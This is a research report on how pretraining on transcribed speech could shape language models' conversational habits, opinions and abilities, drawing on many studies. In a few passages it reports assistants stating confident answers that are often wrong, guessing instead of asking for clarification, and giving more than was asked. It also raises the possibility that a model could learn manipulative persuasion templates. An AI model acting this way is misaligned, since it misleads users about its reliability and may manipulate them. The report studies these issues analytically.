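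*Repair* notes that early research tried to explain why speakers seem to correct themselves so much more often than others prompt them to. Speech recognizers tend to delete these self-corrections, so the transcripts would contain too few examples of people noticing their own mistakes, relative to examples of people questioning someone else's words.

Developers also can't assume that transcripts will contain a request for clarification every 210 words, because a lecture or a product review has one speaker and nobody else to ask "Which one?"

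### Grounding and backchannels

Repair is part of a wider process called grounding, in which people establish that they have understood each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides this process into two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. If Ana says "Take the second left after the bridge" and Dev replies "Second left", his repetition is the evidence. Ana can then say "Yeah, and it's the blue door." They only need to understand each other well enough for their purpose, which here is to get Dev to the house.

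A suitable next turn can also be evidence of understanding, as when someone answers the question that was asked. So can steady attention, such as eye contact, although transcripts don't record it. Another common form is the backchannel, a short listener response such as "yeah" or "mm-hm" that doesn't take over the turn. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) used 137 minutes of conversation in which annotators had marked 574 of 1,888 utterances (30 percent) as backchannels, or about one every 14 seconds.

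Clark and Brennan explain that a listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to ask for repair, which implies understanding but not agreement. Goodwin (1986), in *Between and Within*, separates such responses from those that evaluate what someone has said, such as "Oh wow". "Yeah" and "right" can be either kind of response, and people rely on tone and timing to tell which. The invented passage below shows what might remain of a phone call transcribed without speaker labels.

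> My landlord's keeping the deposit. Right. I think he just hates students. Yeah. So I'm not paying the last month's rent. Mm-hm.

The listener has only shown that she is following the story, but the text reads as if someone confirms each claim, including the doubtful one about the landlord's motives. With speaker labels, a model could at least learn that one person talks while another makes short responses. *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) located backchannels by searching for turns that contained nothing else, which requires a mark at every change of speaker. Without such marks, the simplest pattern for a model to learn is that a word of approval often follows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The effect may be modest, since speech recognizers miss many backchannels.

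### Hedges and expressed confidence

"I think" sometimes expresses doubt and sometimes only tact. A friend who says "I think the train's at six" may well be unsure, while a colleague who has the calendar open and says "I think you've got the wrong day" is being polite. Pauses can help listeners tell the difference. Bögels and colleagues cite research in which people took longer to answer factual questions when they were less confident, and listeners interpreted the delay as a sign of lower confidence. Transcripts record the hedge without the pause that can help readers interpret it.

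Because people also say "I think" to be polite, the phrase is a weaker sign of doubt. Suppose speakers use it in 100 statements, 40 because they are unsure and 60 out of tact. If 24 of the unsure statements and 57 of the tactful ones are correct, 81 of the 100 are correct. A model trained on this speech would associate "I think" with statements that are usually right.

Even a sincere hedge reflects what the speaker knows, which may differ from what the model knows. A model that imitates people will tend to hedge where they do, including on questions it could answer reliably. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found signs of such imitation by adding phrases like "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to factual questions. Models answered less accurately after phrases that expressed certainty than after phrases that expressed doubt. The paper also found that, on question-and-answer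 sites in a popular pretraining dataset, uncertain phrases were associated with answers and certain ones with questions. In conversation, people say "I think" in answers, complaints, requests and jokes, so training on a lot of transcribed conversation might weaken that association.

Post-training then changes how an assistant expresses confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) found that assistants seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When they were asked to state their confidence, 47 percent of their confident answers were wrong. It also found that the people whose judgments are used in preference training tended to rate uncertain wording lower, which would work against hedges learned in pretraining. The models in both studies are now old, but a model trained on more speech would still face the problem of matching its words to its confidence.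 It might say "I think" more often without getting better at judging when it is likely to be wrong. To learn that, it needs training that compares its stated confidence with the accuracy of its own answers.

### How often models check understanding

Assistants often guess what a user means where a person would ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured this using 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own next message. They then used GPT-4 to classify the human and GPT-3.5 messages, after checking its labels against their own.

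The team counted three acts. A clarification question asks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more information, and an acknowledgment is a message that only signals understanding, such as "I see." The table gives the share of messages that contained each act.

| Act | Emotional support: people / GPT-3.5 | Teaching: people / GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
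| Follow-up question | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarification question | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human messages to contain one of these acts. The exception was follow-up questions in teaching, which were about equally common in both.

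A model can ask often and still ask at the wrong moments. The team therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sources agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each ask a follow-up question in 28 percent of messages, but the model chooses which messages at random. They will still match about 60 percent of the time, mostly because neither asks, but kappa will be zero, compared with 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and almost exactly zero for clarification. People don't agree closely with each other about when to ask either, averaging about 0.38 in a comparison on the emotional-support conversations.

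To find the cause, the team trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in stages. Supervised fine-tuning did not clearly change the model's agreement with people, but agreement on all three acts fell as preference training went on. The number of acts changed less consistently. Follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, while acknowledgments rose from 12 to 19 percent. In this model, preference training seems to have harmed the timing of the acts more than their number. In another set of models, trained on human preferences, one common method of preference training reduced the number of acts by 12 percent and kappa, the measure of agreement, by 42.5 percent.

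The preference data for Mistral suggest an explanation. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred answers and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one reply has little reason to reward a question, because its benefit comes later in the conversation.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns and assistants in 2 percent. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants did. Users and assistants have different jobs, so it is fairer to compare the models with people in the assistant's role. In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification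 in only 2 percent of turns. The models' shortage of follow-up questions is clearer, because users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. The tasks in the collections differ, which limits these comparisons.

The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening prompts, some clear and some badly underspecified. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded appropriately about a quarter of the time. They almost always answered directly when that was appropriate, but took the right kind of initiative in only 2 percent of the cases that called for it. The team chose the prompts using a model that predicts whether users will run into trouble, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance, which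 weakens the test. Keeping the cases it had predicted correctly and most confidently should have reduced this problem.

Newer work aims to train models directly to ask clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) presents a benchmark and a training method for getting missing information from users, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) treats asking as one of three choices, along with answering and declining to answer. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that users who answer a clarifying question may feel understood and then check the final answer less carefully, even if it contains errors.

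### Whether more conversation in pretraining would help

The best evidence that models can learn these habits from transcripts comes from *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao et al., 2025). Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B produced hardly any backchannels or fillers when it continued a dialogue, which the researchers attribute to their absence from pretraining. After fine-tuning on about 150,000 utterances of English and a similar amount of Japanese, with labels for the two speakers, this and other models generally produced more backchannels and fillers, and a greater variety of them. Pretraining on automatic transcripts might well be less efficient than this fine-tuning on carefully annotated dialogue.

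Pretraining text may also make models more likely to answer than to ask questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues note that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because pretraining text includes so many instructional articles. Adding conversations in which people ask questions before they help could counteract this tendency in a base model.

Yet models already have much of the ability to ask follow-up questions. A version of GPT-3.5 trained by an older procedure asked them in 29 percent of its emotional-support messages, close to the human rate of 28 percent. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues instructed the chat version to ask more, its rate rose from 11 to 42 percent, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people about when to ask remained poor. On RIFTS, a small Llama model's score rose to 54 percent when a separate predictor signaled when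 to ask. Training on more conversation would be most useful if it taught a model to recognize when to ask without such help, though preference training could still undo the improvement.

Speech isn't the only source of such examples. The supporters, teachers and persuaders in the 2023 comparison were all typing, so the human standard that GPT-3.5 failed to meet came from written dialogue. Web forums such as StackExchange already supply plenty of it. But forum users can leave a thread, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users there often start a repair without completing it. Someone who asks "Which Sam?" in a spoken conversation will usually get an answer, so repairs may be completed more often in transcripts.

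The most useful recordings would probably be labeled conversations in which one person has to find out what another needs, such as tutoring sessions, technical support calls and radio advice programs. General collections of online video would contain far fewer of these exchanges per hour.

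## The claims, opinions and advertising in recorded talk

Tutoring sessions and radio advice programs contain factual claims, opinions and sometimes sales pitches. A model that learns conversational habits from such recordings will also learn from their content, including what the speakers treat as true, acceptable and ordinary. Web text already contains plenty of errors, opinions and advertising, so the effect of adding speech depends on how the two differ.

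### How accurate recorded talk is

The largest audit, the Brookings Institution's *Audible reckoning* (2023), searched transcripts of 36,603 episodes from 79 prominent American political podcasts. It looked for statements that the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false, and for terms linked to misleading claims about the 2020 election and the coronavirus pandemic. About one episode in 20 contained a false or unsubstantiated claim, and nearly 70 percent of the podcasters had made at least one. These figures are probably too low, because the search could find only claims on its lists, and speech recognition errors hid some of those.

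The rate varied greatly by period and show. Between the election and January 6, 2021, more than 28 percent of episodes contained claims of election fraud. Ten shows, all with conservative hosts, made over 60 percent of the flagged claims. The accuracy of a podcast collection may therefore depend heavily on whether it includes a few particular shows. An earlier audit, Brookings' *The challenge of detecting misinformation in podcasting*, used automatic matching on more than 8,000 episodes and found potentially false information in over a tenth of them.

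The rates found in audits of health videos vary widely by subject. The figures below on cannabis oil and prostate cancer come from the review *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)*, and those on arthritis and high blood pressure come from *What are the ways in which social media is used*, a review about alternative medicine. The last two rows come from *TikTok and adolescent vision health* and *Assessing the scientific quality of radiotherapy popularization videos on BiliBili and TikTok*.

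| Videos | Share with false or misleading content |
|---|---|
| Cannabis oil and skin cancer (10 most-viewed on YouTube) | 100% |
| Prostate cancer (YouTube) | 76% |
| Chinese medicine for inflammatory arthritis (YouTube) | 46% |
| High blood pressure (YouTube) | 33% |
| Short-sightedness (168 top videos on TikTok) | 10% |
| Radiotherapy (200 videos on TikTok and BiliBili) | 9% |

Audits also define misinformation differently, and most of the cancer studies used no standard tool to measure it. None of these rates describes speech in general. Researchers audit political shows because they are influential, and cannabis-oil videos because they expect to find misinformation. Fact-checkers don't rate the central claims of sermons, which are common in Litterer and colleagues' podcast corpus.

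Rates per episode or video are also a poor measure of how much false text a model would read. Episodes in that corpus average about 6,000 words. If one political episode in 20 contained a single false claim of 50 words, only about one word in 2,400 would belong to a false claim. In the radiotherapy audit, the median length was 67 seconds for low-quality videos and 645 seconds for high-quality ones, so a typical high-quality video would supply nearly ten times as many words.

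Much of what people say on podcasts can't be checked. For *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (2025), annotators reviewed 1,960 utterances from seven episodes about news, politics and health. They marked 300 (15 percent) as claims worth checking, most of them about numbers. The rest included 402 expressions of emotion or opinion, 328 personal experiences and 326 greetings, questions and fillers. Training on such transcripts would expose a model to many examples of people supporting their views with personal stories.

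These audits didn't score web articles the same way, so they cannot show whether recorded talk is less accurate than the web. There is better reason to think that errors in talk are less likely to be followed by a correction.

### Why errors in talk often go uncorrected

Listeners usually can't correct a mistake in a podcast episode, as they could in a Wikipedia article, or reply underneath, as they could to a false post on social media. Brookings points out that some apps let listeners review a whole series but not respond to individual episodes. Many podcasts also have no editor or fact-checker, according to *Everything We Hear* (2024). YouTube viewers can comment on a video, but a transcript leaves the comments out.

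Spoken claims are also harder to find. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* that speakers often split a claim across several turns. In an invented example, Ana says, "They tested those supplements in Sweden, didn't they?" Dev says, "Yeah, on thousands of people." Ana replies, "And hardly anyone got ill." No single turn contains the whole claim that a large Swedish trial proved the supplements effective.

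Chun and colleagues tested how context affects a text-only fact-checking system, using 1,000 two-person dialogues. They measured how often the system would rate a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 50 percent. It scored 74 percent with the preceding 15 seconds of talk and 79 percent with the full dialogue. A developer who filters transcripts sentence by sentence would therefore miss some false claims that are recognizable in context.

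Hosts may also repeat a false claim for months. Chun and colleagues trace false statements about Covid vaccines through episodes of *The Joe Rogan Experience* between April and December 2021. More than 270 health professionals objected in an open letter in January 2022. Training data that includes web text would probably contain the letter and news reports about it, while data drawn mostly from podcasts might contain only the original claims. The repetition could matter because Krestnikov's small models were less affected by random mistakes than by systematic ones.

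Transcription can create a false claim by removing the speaker's tone. Readers often take sarcasm literally, so "Oh sure, the moon landing was fake" may look sincere in a transcript. But conversation also contains a kind of correction that articles lack. When a co-host says "That can't be right" and the speaker backs down, the correction appears right after the error, and a model could learn from both.

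### Political leaning

Popular American political podcasts lean to the right, mainly because conservative hosts produce more episodes each. Brookings chose the shows in its audit from Apple's top-100 lists and recommendations. There were fewer than twice as many conservative shows as liberal ones, but the conservative shows had released an average of 620 episodes each, compared with 275 for the liberal shows. In *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025) chose shows in a similar way and collected 9,166 episodes from 31 right-leaning podcasts and 3,156 from 21 left-leaning ones.

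Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, compared 320 online shows with a political lean and found that the right-leaning ones had substantially larger audiences, even among supposedly nonpolitical shows. This difference would affect a training set only if the developer chose recordings by popularity, since the size of a show's audience doesn't change the length of its transcript.

Much recorded talk has little to do with politics. *Podcast Outcasts* (2024) compared podcasts on YouTube with those on Rumble, a rival video platform, and found that YouTube's tended to cover subjects such as sports, cars and music. Television news is more political, and its balance depends on which channels are included. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) uses transcripts of 408,464 episodes from six American channels, including Fox News and MSNBC, divided into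 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or roughly 3.7 billion tokens in total. That is nearly as much as all the YouTube text in the Common Pile, so leaving out one or two channels could noticeably change the politics of a speech collection.

Web text, by contrast, leans left. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify English documents sampled from four open pretraining sets, leaving out code and mathematics. Between 4.5 and 6.2 percent of the documents in each set had a political leaning, with 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

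Adding American political podcasts would therefore probably reduce the leftward skew. In Dolma 3, one of the four sets, 3.84 percent of the documents lean left and 2.17 percent lean right, a ratio of 1.77. Suppose a developer replaced a tenth of the documents with transcripts, and 6 percent of those transcripts were political, three leaning right for each one leaning left. The ratio would fall to 1.5. Replacing a third of the documents would make the two sides almost equal. Transcripts of lectures and sports shows would have much less effect.

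### Advertising and the friendly host

Advertisements on a web page usually sit in separate boxes, which software can often remove when it extracts the article. Podcast hosts commonly read advertisements themselves, in the same voice as the rest of the show. The following passage is invented.

> So that's what the doctor told me. And honestly, the other thing that's helped me sleep is this mattress. You guys know I don't recommend stuff I don't use. Put in my name for ten percent off. Anyway, back to the clinic.

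The text doesn't mark where the paid part begins and ends. A model would learn to recognize the discount code, as a human reader does. But the sentence about sleep looks like the personal testimony around it, so the model may also learn that people tend to mention a brand when they tell a story about their health. Models already learn something similar from sponsored articles and written product reviews.

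Advertisements could make up a significant part of the text. Three one-minute advertisements in a 40-minute episode would take up 7.5 percent of the airtime. The usual method of removing duplicates compares whole documents, so it would miss an advertisement repeated across episodes that are otherwise different. Litterer and colleagues' software for identifying podcast hosts mislabeled the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because he appears in a common podcast advertisement.

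Video creators also ask viewers to like, subscribe and follow. Transcripts probably contain more of these requests than creators make, since Whisper sometimes inserts them when transcribing silence or music. A base model should learn that they belong near the beginning or end of a video. They would be easy to spot and train away if an assistant ever produced them.

Podcast hosts say "you guys" and "as you know" to thousands of strangers, and regular listeners may come to feel that they know the host personally. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, and Chun and colleagues cite work showing that it makes familiar voices seem more credible. Litterer and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 percent of podcast listeners said they had bought something because of a podcast and 36 percent said they had changed their lifestyle because of one. *Time to listen*, an article on science podcasts,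 warns that sponsors can influence the advice a host gives even when the host discloses the sponsorship.

When a friend says "Trust me, I use it myself", the listener can usually assume that nobody paid for the remark. A host may be paid to say the same words. A model trained on both would learn to combine warmth, personal testimony and a recommendation, but would have no reliable evidence of the speaker's motive. It would also learn cruder methods of persuasion. Misleading voice notes on WhatsApp tend to follow a template, which Chun and colleagues describe as a greeting, a claim to inside knowledge, an emotional appeal, a false statement and a call to act. A base model that had read many such notes could probably write another on request. None of these studies tested whether an assistant would use such methods without being asked.

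### Moral and offensive language

People moralize less in everyday talk than they think they do. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants estimated that about a fifth of their conversations touched on morality. The researchers then examined 50,961 short recordings that the phones of 542 other Americans had made at random moments during the day. At least three trained assistants read each transcript and looked for moral content, whether about matters such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity or simply about right and wrong. They found it in 4.7 percent of the recordings.

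The rate for 111,886 Facebook posts was 2.2 percent, which is weak evidence that people talk about morality more in speech than in writing. Software rather than people classified the posts, and a recorded snippet may be longer or shorter than a post. The speakers also weren't a cross-section of the public, since they included cancer patients and people who had recently separated from a spouse.

The examples of moral language from Facebook and from the recordings differ more clearly than the rates do. Facebook users wrote about liberty, justice and the failings of the government. In the recordings, a parent tells a child "I love you", someone warns a child about a punishment, and someone finds a thing disgusting. Training data drawn from private talk would thus contain moral concerns mostly about particular people and incidents, with fewer general statements of principle.

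Political podcasts are much harsher. Rizwan and colleagues divided their episodes into segments of up to a minute and scored each with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is. They identified 8,634 highly toxic segments in right-leaning shows, or 0.9 per episode, and 7,124 in left-leaning ones, or 2.3 per episode. The difference may reflect the style of a few shows, since two podcasts produced about 45 percent of the left-leaning total. Two people checked 100 of the flagged segments from right-leaning shows and judged 86 to be toxic, vulgar or attacking, a definition broad enough to cover a lot of joking and swearing.

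The researchers warn against using their figures to estimate how common toxic talk is in podcasts generally. They also didn't score web text, so it's unclear whether podcasts would expose a model to more offensive language than forum posts already do.

### Talk for the public and talk among intimates

What speakers feel free to say depends on who is listening. A newsreader must consider an employer and often a regulator. Podcasters tend to feel freer. Brookings quotes one who reassured his co-host, Senator Ted Cruz, after a crude joke, "It's a podcast: you can say whatever you want!" But this frankness is partly a performance. The host wants to entertain the strangers who are listening, and will probably leave out private matters such as a sister's divorce.

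Friends and relatives talk about private matters such as divorce. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* describes gossip, complaints and reproaches as genres of moral communication, in which people work out together what counts as bad behavior. Much of this talk is about people who aren't present. In one of the recordings that Atari and colleagues collected, a speaker mentions that a man is serving time in Virginia. That remark may be proper between two people who know him, but repeating it to a stranger may breach his privacy.

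People show discretion mainly by choosing whom to tell, but a transcript of a private conversation leaves out the people they chose not to tell. A model trained on many such transcripts might infer that people freely discuss the illnesses, debts and crimes of others. It would have less evidence about when people keep secrets, except where someone says "Don't tell her I told you". A model trained on public talk would learn nearly the opposite, because public speakers express strong opinions about politicians and celebrities but are more restrained about private individuals.

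Either pattern could be useful in an assistant if the model also learned when to use it. Someone asking about a worrying symptom may want a close friend's plain language without the friend's willingness to pass the news on. These effects on frankness and discretion are inferences from the kinds of talk, since none of these studies trained a model on private conversations and tested how it handled secrets.

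### Whether opinions in the data reach the model

Experiments on small models have shown that opinions in training text can change a model's answers. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then tested the models on 62 political statements and used the answers to score each model from −10 to 10 on an economic scale and a social scale. Lower scores were further left on the economic scale and more liberal on the social scale.

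The largest reported change was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Longer training or more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that Reddit changed the social score more because its users argue more about social issues. That may be true of podcasts as well.

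The training also affected how the models detected misinformation. When the team fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa for this task, both the left-leaning and right-leaning ones were stricter with media from the opposing side than with media from their own.

The closest test on speech is *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023). The researchers adapted versions of BERT, another early model, each to one week of coronavirus news from a single outlet. The training text for each version was about 12,600 sentences from web articles, television transcripts or radio transcripts. The researchers then reworded survey questions as sentences with a blank, such as one where "necessary" or "unnecessary" could describe closing most businesses, and measured how much the training had changed the probability of each answer.

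The study compared these changes with the answers of people who relied on the same outlet for news. The correlation was 0.46 with web articles and 0.27 for the original BERT, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, though the margins of error overlap slightly. Television and radio transcripts gave similar results to articles, with a correlation of 0.49 for NPR's radio programs. On questions about the economy, the overall correlation was only 0.10. The study suggests that a model can absorb an outlet's views from transcripts about as well as from articles, at least when the speech is professional news.

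A newer experiment, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model and a more careful comparison. The team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then went through standard post-training in English.

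When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favorable answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. If the two models were equally favorable, that figure would be about 50 percent. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favorable, but by less, so the scripting itself had an effect beyond that of the language and subject. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

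The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. All three experiments added the slanted text at the end of pretraining, where it may have more influence than the same text scattered among trillions of other tokens. They therefore show that a model can pick up opinions from its training data, but they are a poor guide to how much its opinions would shift if transcribed speech made up a tenth of an ordinary training mix.

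Studies of complete training sets avoid that problem but can't establish cause. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the answers of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already 0.92 between the base version of Olmo 3 and its main pretraining set. However, the stances in the four pretraining sets correlated with each other at 0.96. A model would therefore appear to match almost any of them, including those it wasn't trained on, and eight issues are too few to tell the sets apart.

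*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) tested language models on 32 questions from American Supreme Court cases. The answers from two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the same family, correlated with the opinions in their pretraining data at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the American public's answers. These correlations are strong for opinion data, but they leave more than half of the variation between questions unexplained.

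Post-training may strengthen a political leaning from pretraining. In the two post-training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 4.5 and 6.3 to 1, a greater imbalance than in any of the pretraining sets. An assistant might therefore still give left-leaning answers even if its base model was trained on more right-leaning talk.

Recorded speech could have the most influence in languages where a government controls much of the available material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8 percent of the web data in some less-resourced languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Broadcasters are an obvious source of more text in such languages, and many are state-run. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly within their borders, and found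 that commercial models described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. A developer who transcribes a state broadcaster's archive to improve a model's grasp of a language could easily add to that bias.

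## What models trained on transcripts have been measured to do

The experiments on news show that a model can absorb opinions from its training text. But researchers who train models on transcripts have mostly measured abilities, such as whether the models answer exam questions, parse sentences or follow a phone call better than models trained on written text. Their results give a reasonable picture of how transcripts affect these abilities, but almost no direct evidence of how they affect a model's values.

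### One kind of web text at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Register Always Matters*. They used a classifier to sort English web pages by register, then trained otherwise identical models on one register each, plus a baseline model on a random sample of the whole collection. The "Spoken" register consists of interviews and speeches. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. They averaged each model's scores on nine tests of common sense, science and general knowledge.

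| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The Spoken model came eighth of the 12 single-register models, 3.5 points below the one trained on unsorted text. It narrowly beat the model trained on news, so edited prose doesn't guarantee a better score. The Spoken and unsorted models were almost level at about 34 percent after 2 billion tokens, but over the rest of training the Spoken model gained 8 points and the unsorted model nearly 12. Interviews and speeches evidently contain less per token of what helps a model on these tests than unsorted text does.

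The exception was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require background knowledge, where training on spoken text improved the results. Models trained on opinion pieces also did well on it. This may be because people in interviews and opinion pieces often explain why they or others did something, but the study didn't test this.

Few developers would train only on speech, so the second part of the study is more relevant. In it, Myntti and colleagues combined the registers in equal shares, adding one at a time to a mix that already did well.

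| Mix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, description, and pages that both instruct and inform | 46.6% |
| With opinion added | 47.5% |
| With narrative added as well | 47.2% |
| With discussion forums added as well | 46.4% |
| With spoken text added as well | 46.5% |

The paper reports a significant drop in score when discussion and spoken text are added to the training data. Its figures show that the score dropped when discussion was added and hardly changed when spoken text was added next. Each addition also reduced the share of everything else, including the forum posts, which could have hidden a small harm from the spoken text. Still, a model whose training text was one seventh spoken, above the one-tenth threshold suggested earlier for a major source, did slightly better than the model trained on unsorted web text.

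These results may not carry over to a large collection of automatic transcripts. The Spoken pages are interviews and speeches that people posted as web text, usually after tidying them. They should have fewer recognition errors than Whisper's output and show more clearly who is speaking. The category also leaves out religious sermons, which are a large part of what podcasts contain. The classifier puts them under Opinion, the register that raised the score most when the team added it.

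The collection also held only 32 billion tokens of spoken text, so the Spoken model was trained on all of it 3.1 times, while most of the others were trained on new text throughout. Earlier research cited in the paper found that up to four passes do little harm, so repetition probably explains only a small part of the gap. The team trained one model for each dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. None of the nine tests measured values or how a model behaves in a conversation.

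### A model trained on French broadcasts

The largest published experiment in training a text model on automatic transcripts dates from 2022, when Pelloin and colleagues trained the FlauBERT-Oral models on the 3.5 billion words of French television and radio described earlier. These models have 137 million parameters and learn by filling in words hidden from a passage, which makes them good at analyzing text but not at writing it. The starting point was FlauBERT, which had been trained on 71 gigabytes of written French, mostly web pages.

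The team tried four setups. It continued training FlauBERT on the transcripts, trained a new model on a balanced mix of transcripts and written text, and trained two new models on transcripts alone, one with FlauBERT's tokenizer and one with a new tokenizer built from the transcripts. The written text came from Wikipedia and the press, and the team removed its punctuation and capitals to match the transcripts.

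| Training text | Errors in understanding phone calls | News classification (F1) | Parsing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text only | 12.4% | 0.809 | 85.55% |
| Written text, then transcripts | 12.0% | 0.817 | 86.81% |
| Balanced mix | 12.5% | 0.820 | 86.33% |
| Transcripts only | 12.4% | 0.824 | 87.65% |
| Transcripts only, new tokenizer | 12.2% | 0.824 | 87.54% |

For the first task, the models labeled important details, such as the city or the type of room, in transcripts of phone calls about hotel bookings. Their scores differed by less than the margin of error, which was about 0.7 points for each model, so training on broadcasts had no clear effect on performance.

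In the second task, the models sorted short television news items into 14 subjects, such as sport or the environment. The models trained on transcripts did better, and the gap was widest at the start. After one pass through the training examples, the transcript-only model with the old tokenizer had an F1 score of 0.811, and the text-trained model had 0.780. F1 combines the share of each subject's items that a model finds with the share of its choices that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

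But the news items came from the evening programs of four channels between 2017 and 2019, and the pretraining transcripts included evening news from the same channels between 2013 and 2020. The transcripts therefore probably contained many of the test items, though without the subject labels. The transcript-trained models' advantage may come from earlier training on those stories rather than from learning how people talk.

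The third task was parsing, or working out the grammar of a sentence. The score is the share of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right kind of link. In "my sister phoned", it should attach "sister" to "phoned" as the subject. The recordings included family dinners, work meetings and interviews, which have little in common with news broadcasts. The transcript-only model beat the text-trained one by 2.1 points, which looks like good evidence that it had learned the grammar of spoken French.

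A simple control undermines that reading by showing that most of FlauBERT's trouble with speech came from missing periods. The test transcripts had no punctuation, but FlauBERT had learned from punctuated text. The researchers put a period at the end of each utterance before FlauBERT read it, and did not pass these periods on to the parser. FlauBERT's score rose from 85.55 to 87.48 percent, which closed about nine tenths of the gap. Since current speech recognizers usually add punctuation, a developer repeating the experiment today should expect a much smaller benefit.

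One disadvantage of the transcripts was that they never contained words outside the recognizer's fixed vocabulary. On those words, parsing accuracy fell by 14 points for the transcript-only model and 11.5 points for the text-trained model, which left the transcript-only model slightly behind. Modern recognizers have no fixed vocabulary, but they still have trouble with rare words, so a weaker form of the problem probably remains.

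### How much speech the mixing experiments favor

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the best mix of training data, sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. One format, "audio transcript", covers material such as interviews, court hearings, podcasts and lectures. It made up 2.5 percent of the crawl, so the training data of a model trained only on web pages already includes some transcribed speech.

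To find better proportions, the team trained 512 very small models on different mixes and fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the mix. The team then searched for the mix with the best predicted results on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

| Mix or filter | Share of audio transcripts |
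|---|---|
| Original crawl | 2.5% |
| Best predicted mix for MMLU | 0.2% |
| Best predicted mix for HellaSwag | 1.2% |
| Best predicted mix for both | 0.1% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu quality filter | 1.7% |
| After the DCLM quality filter | 5.1% |

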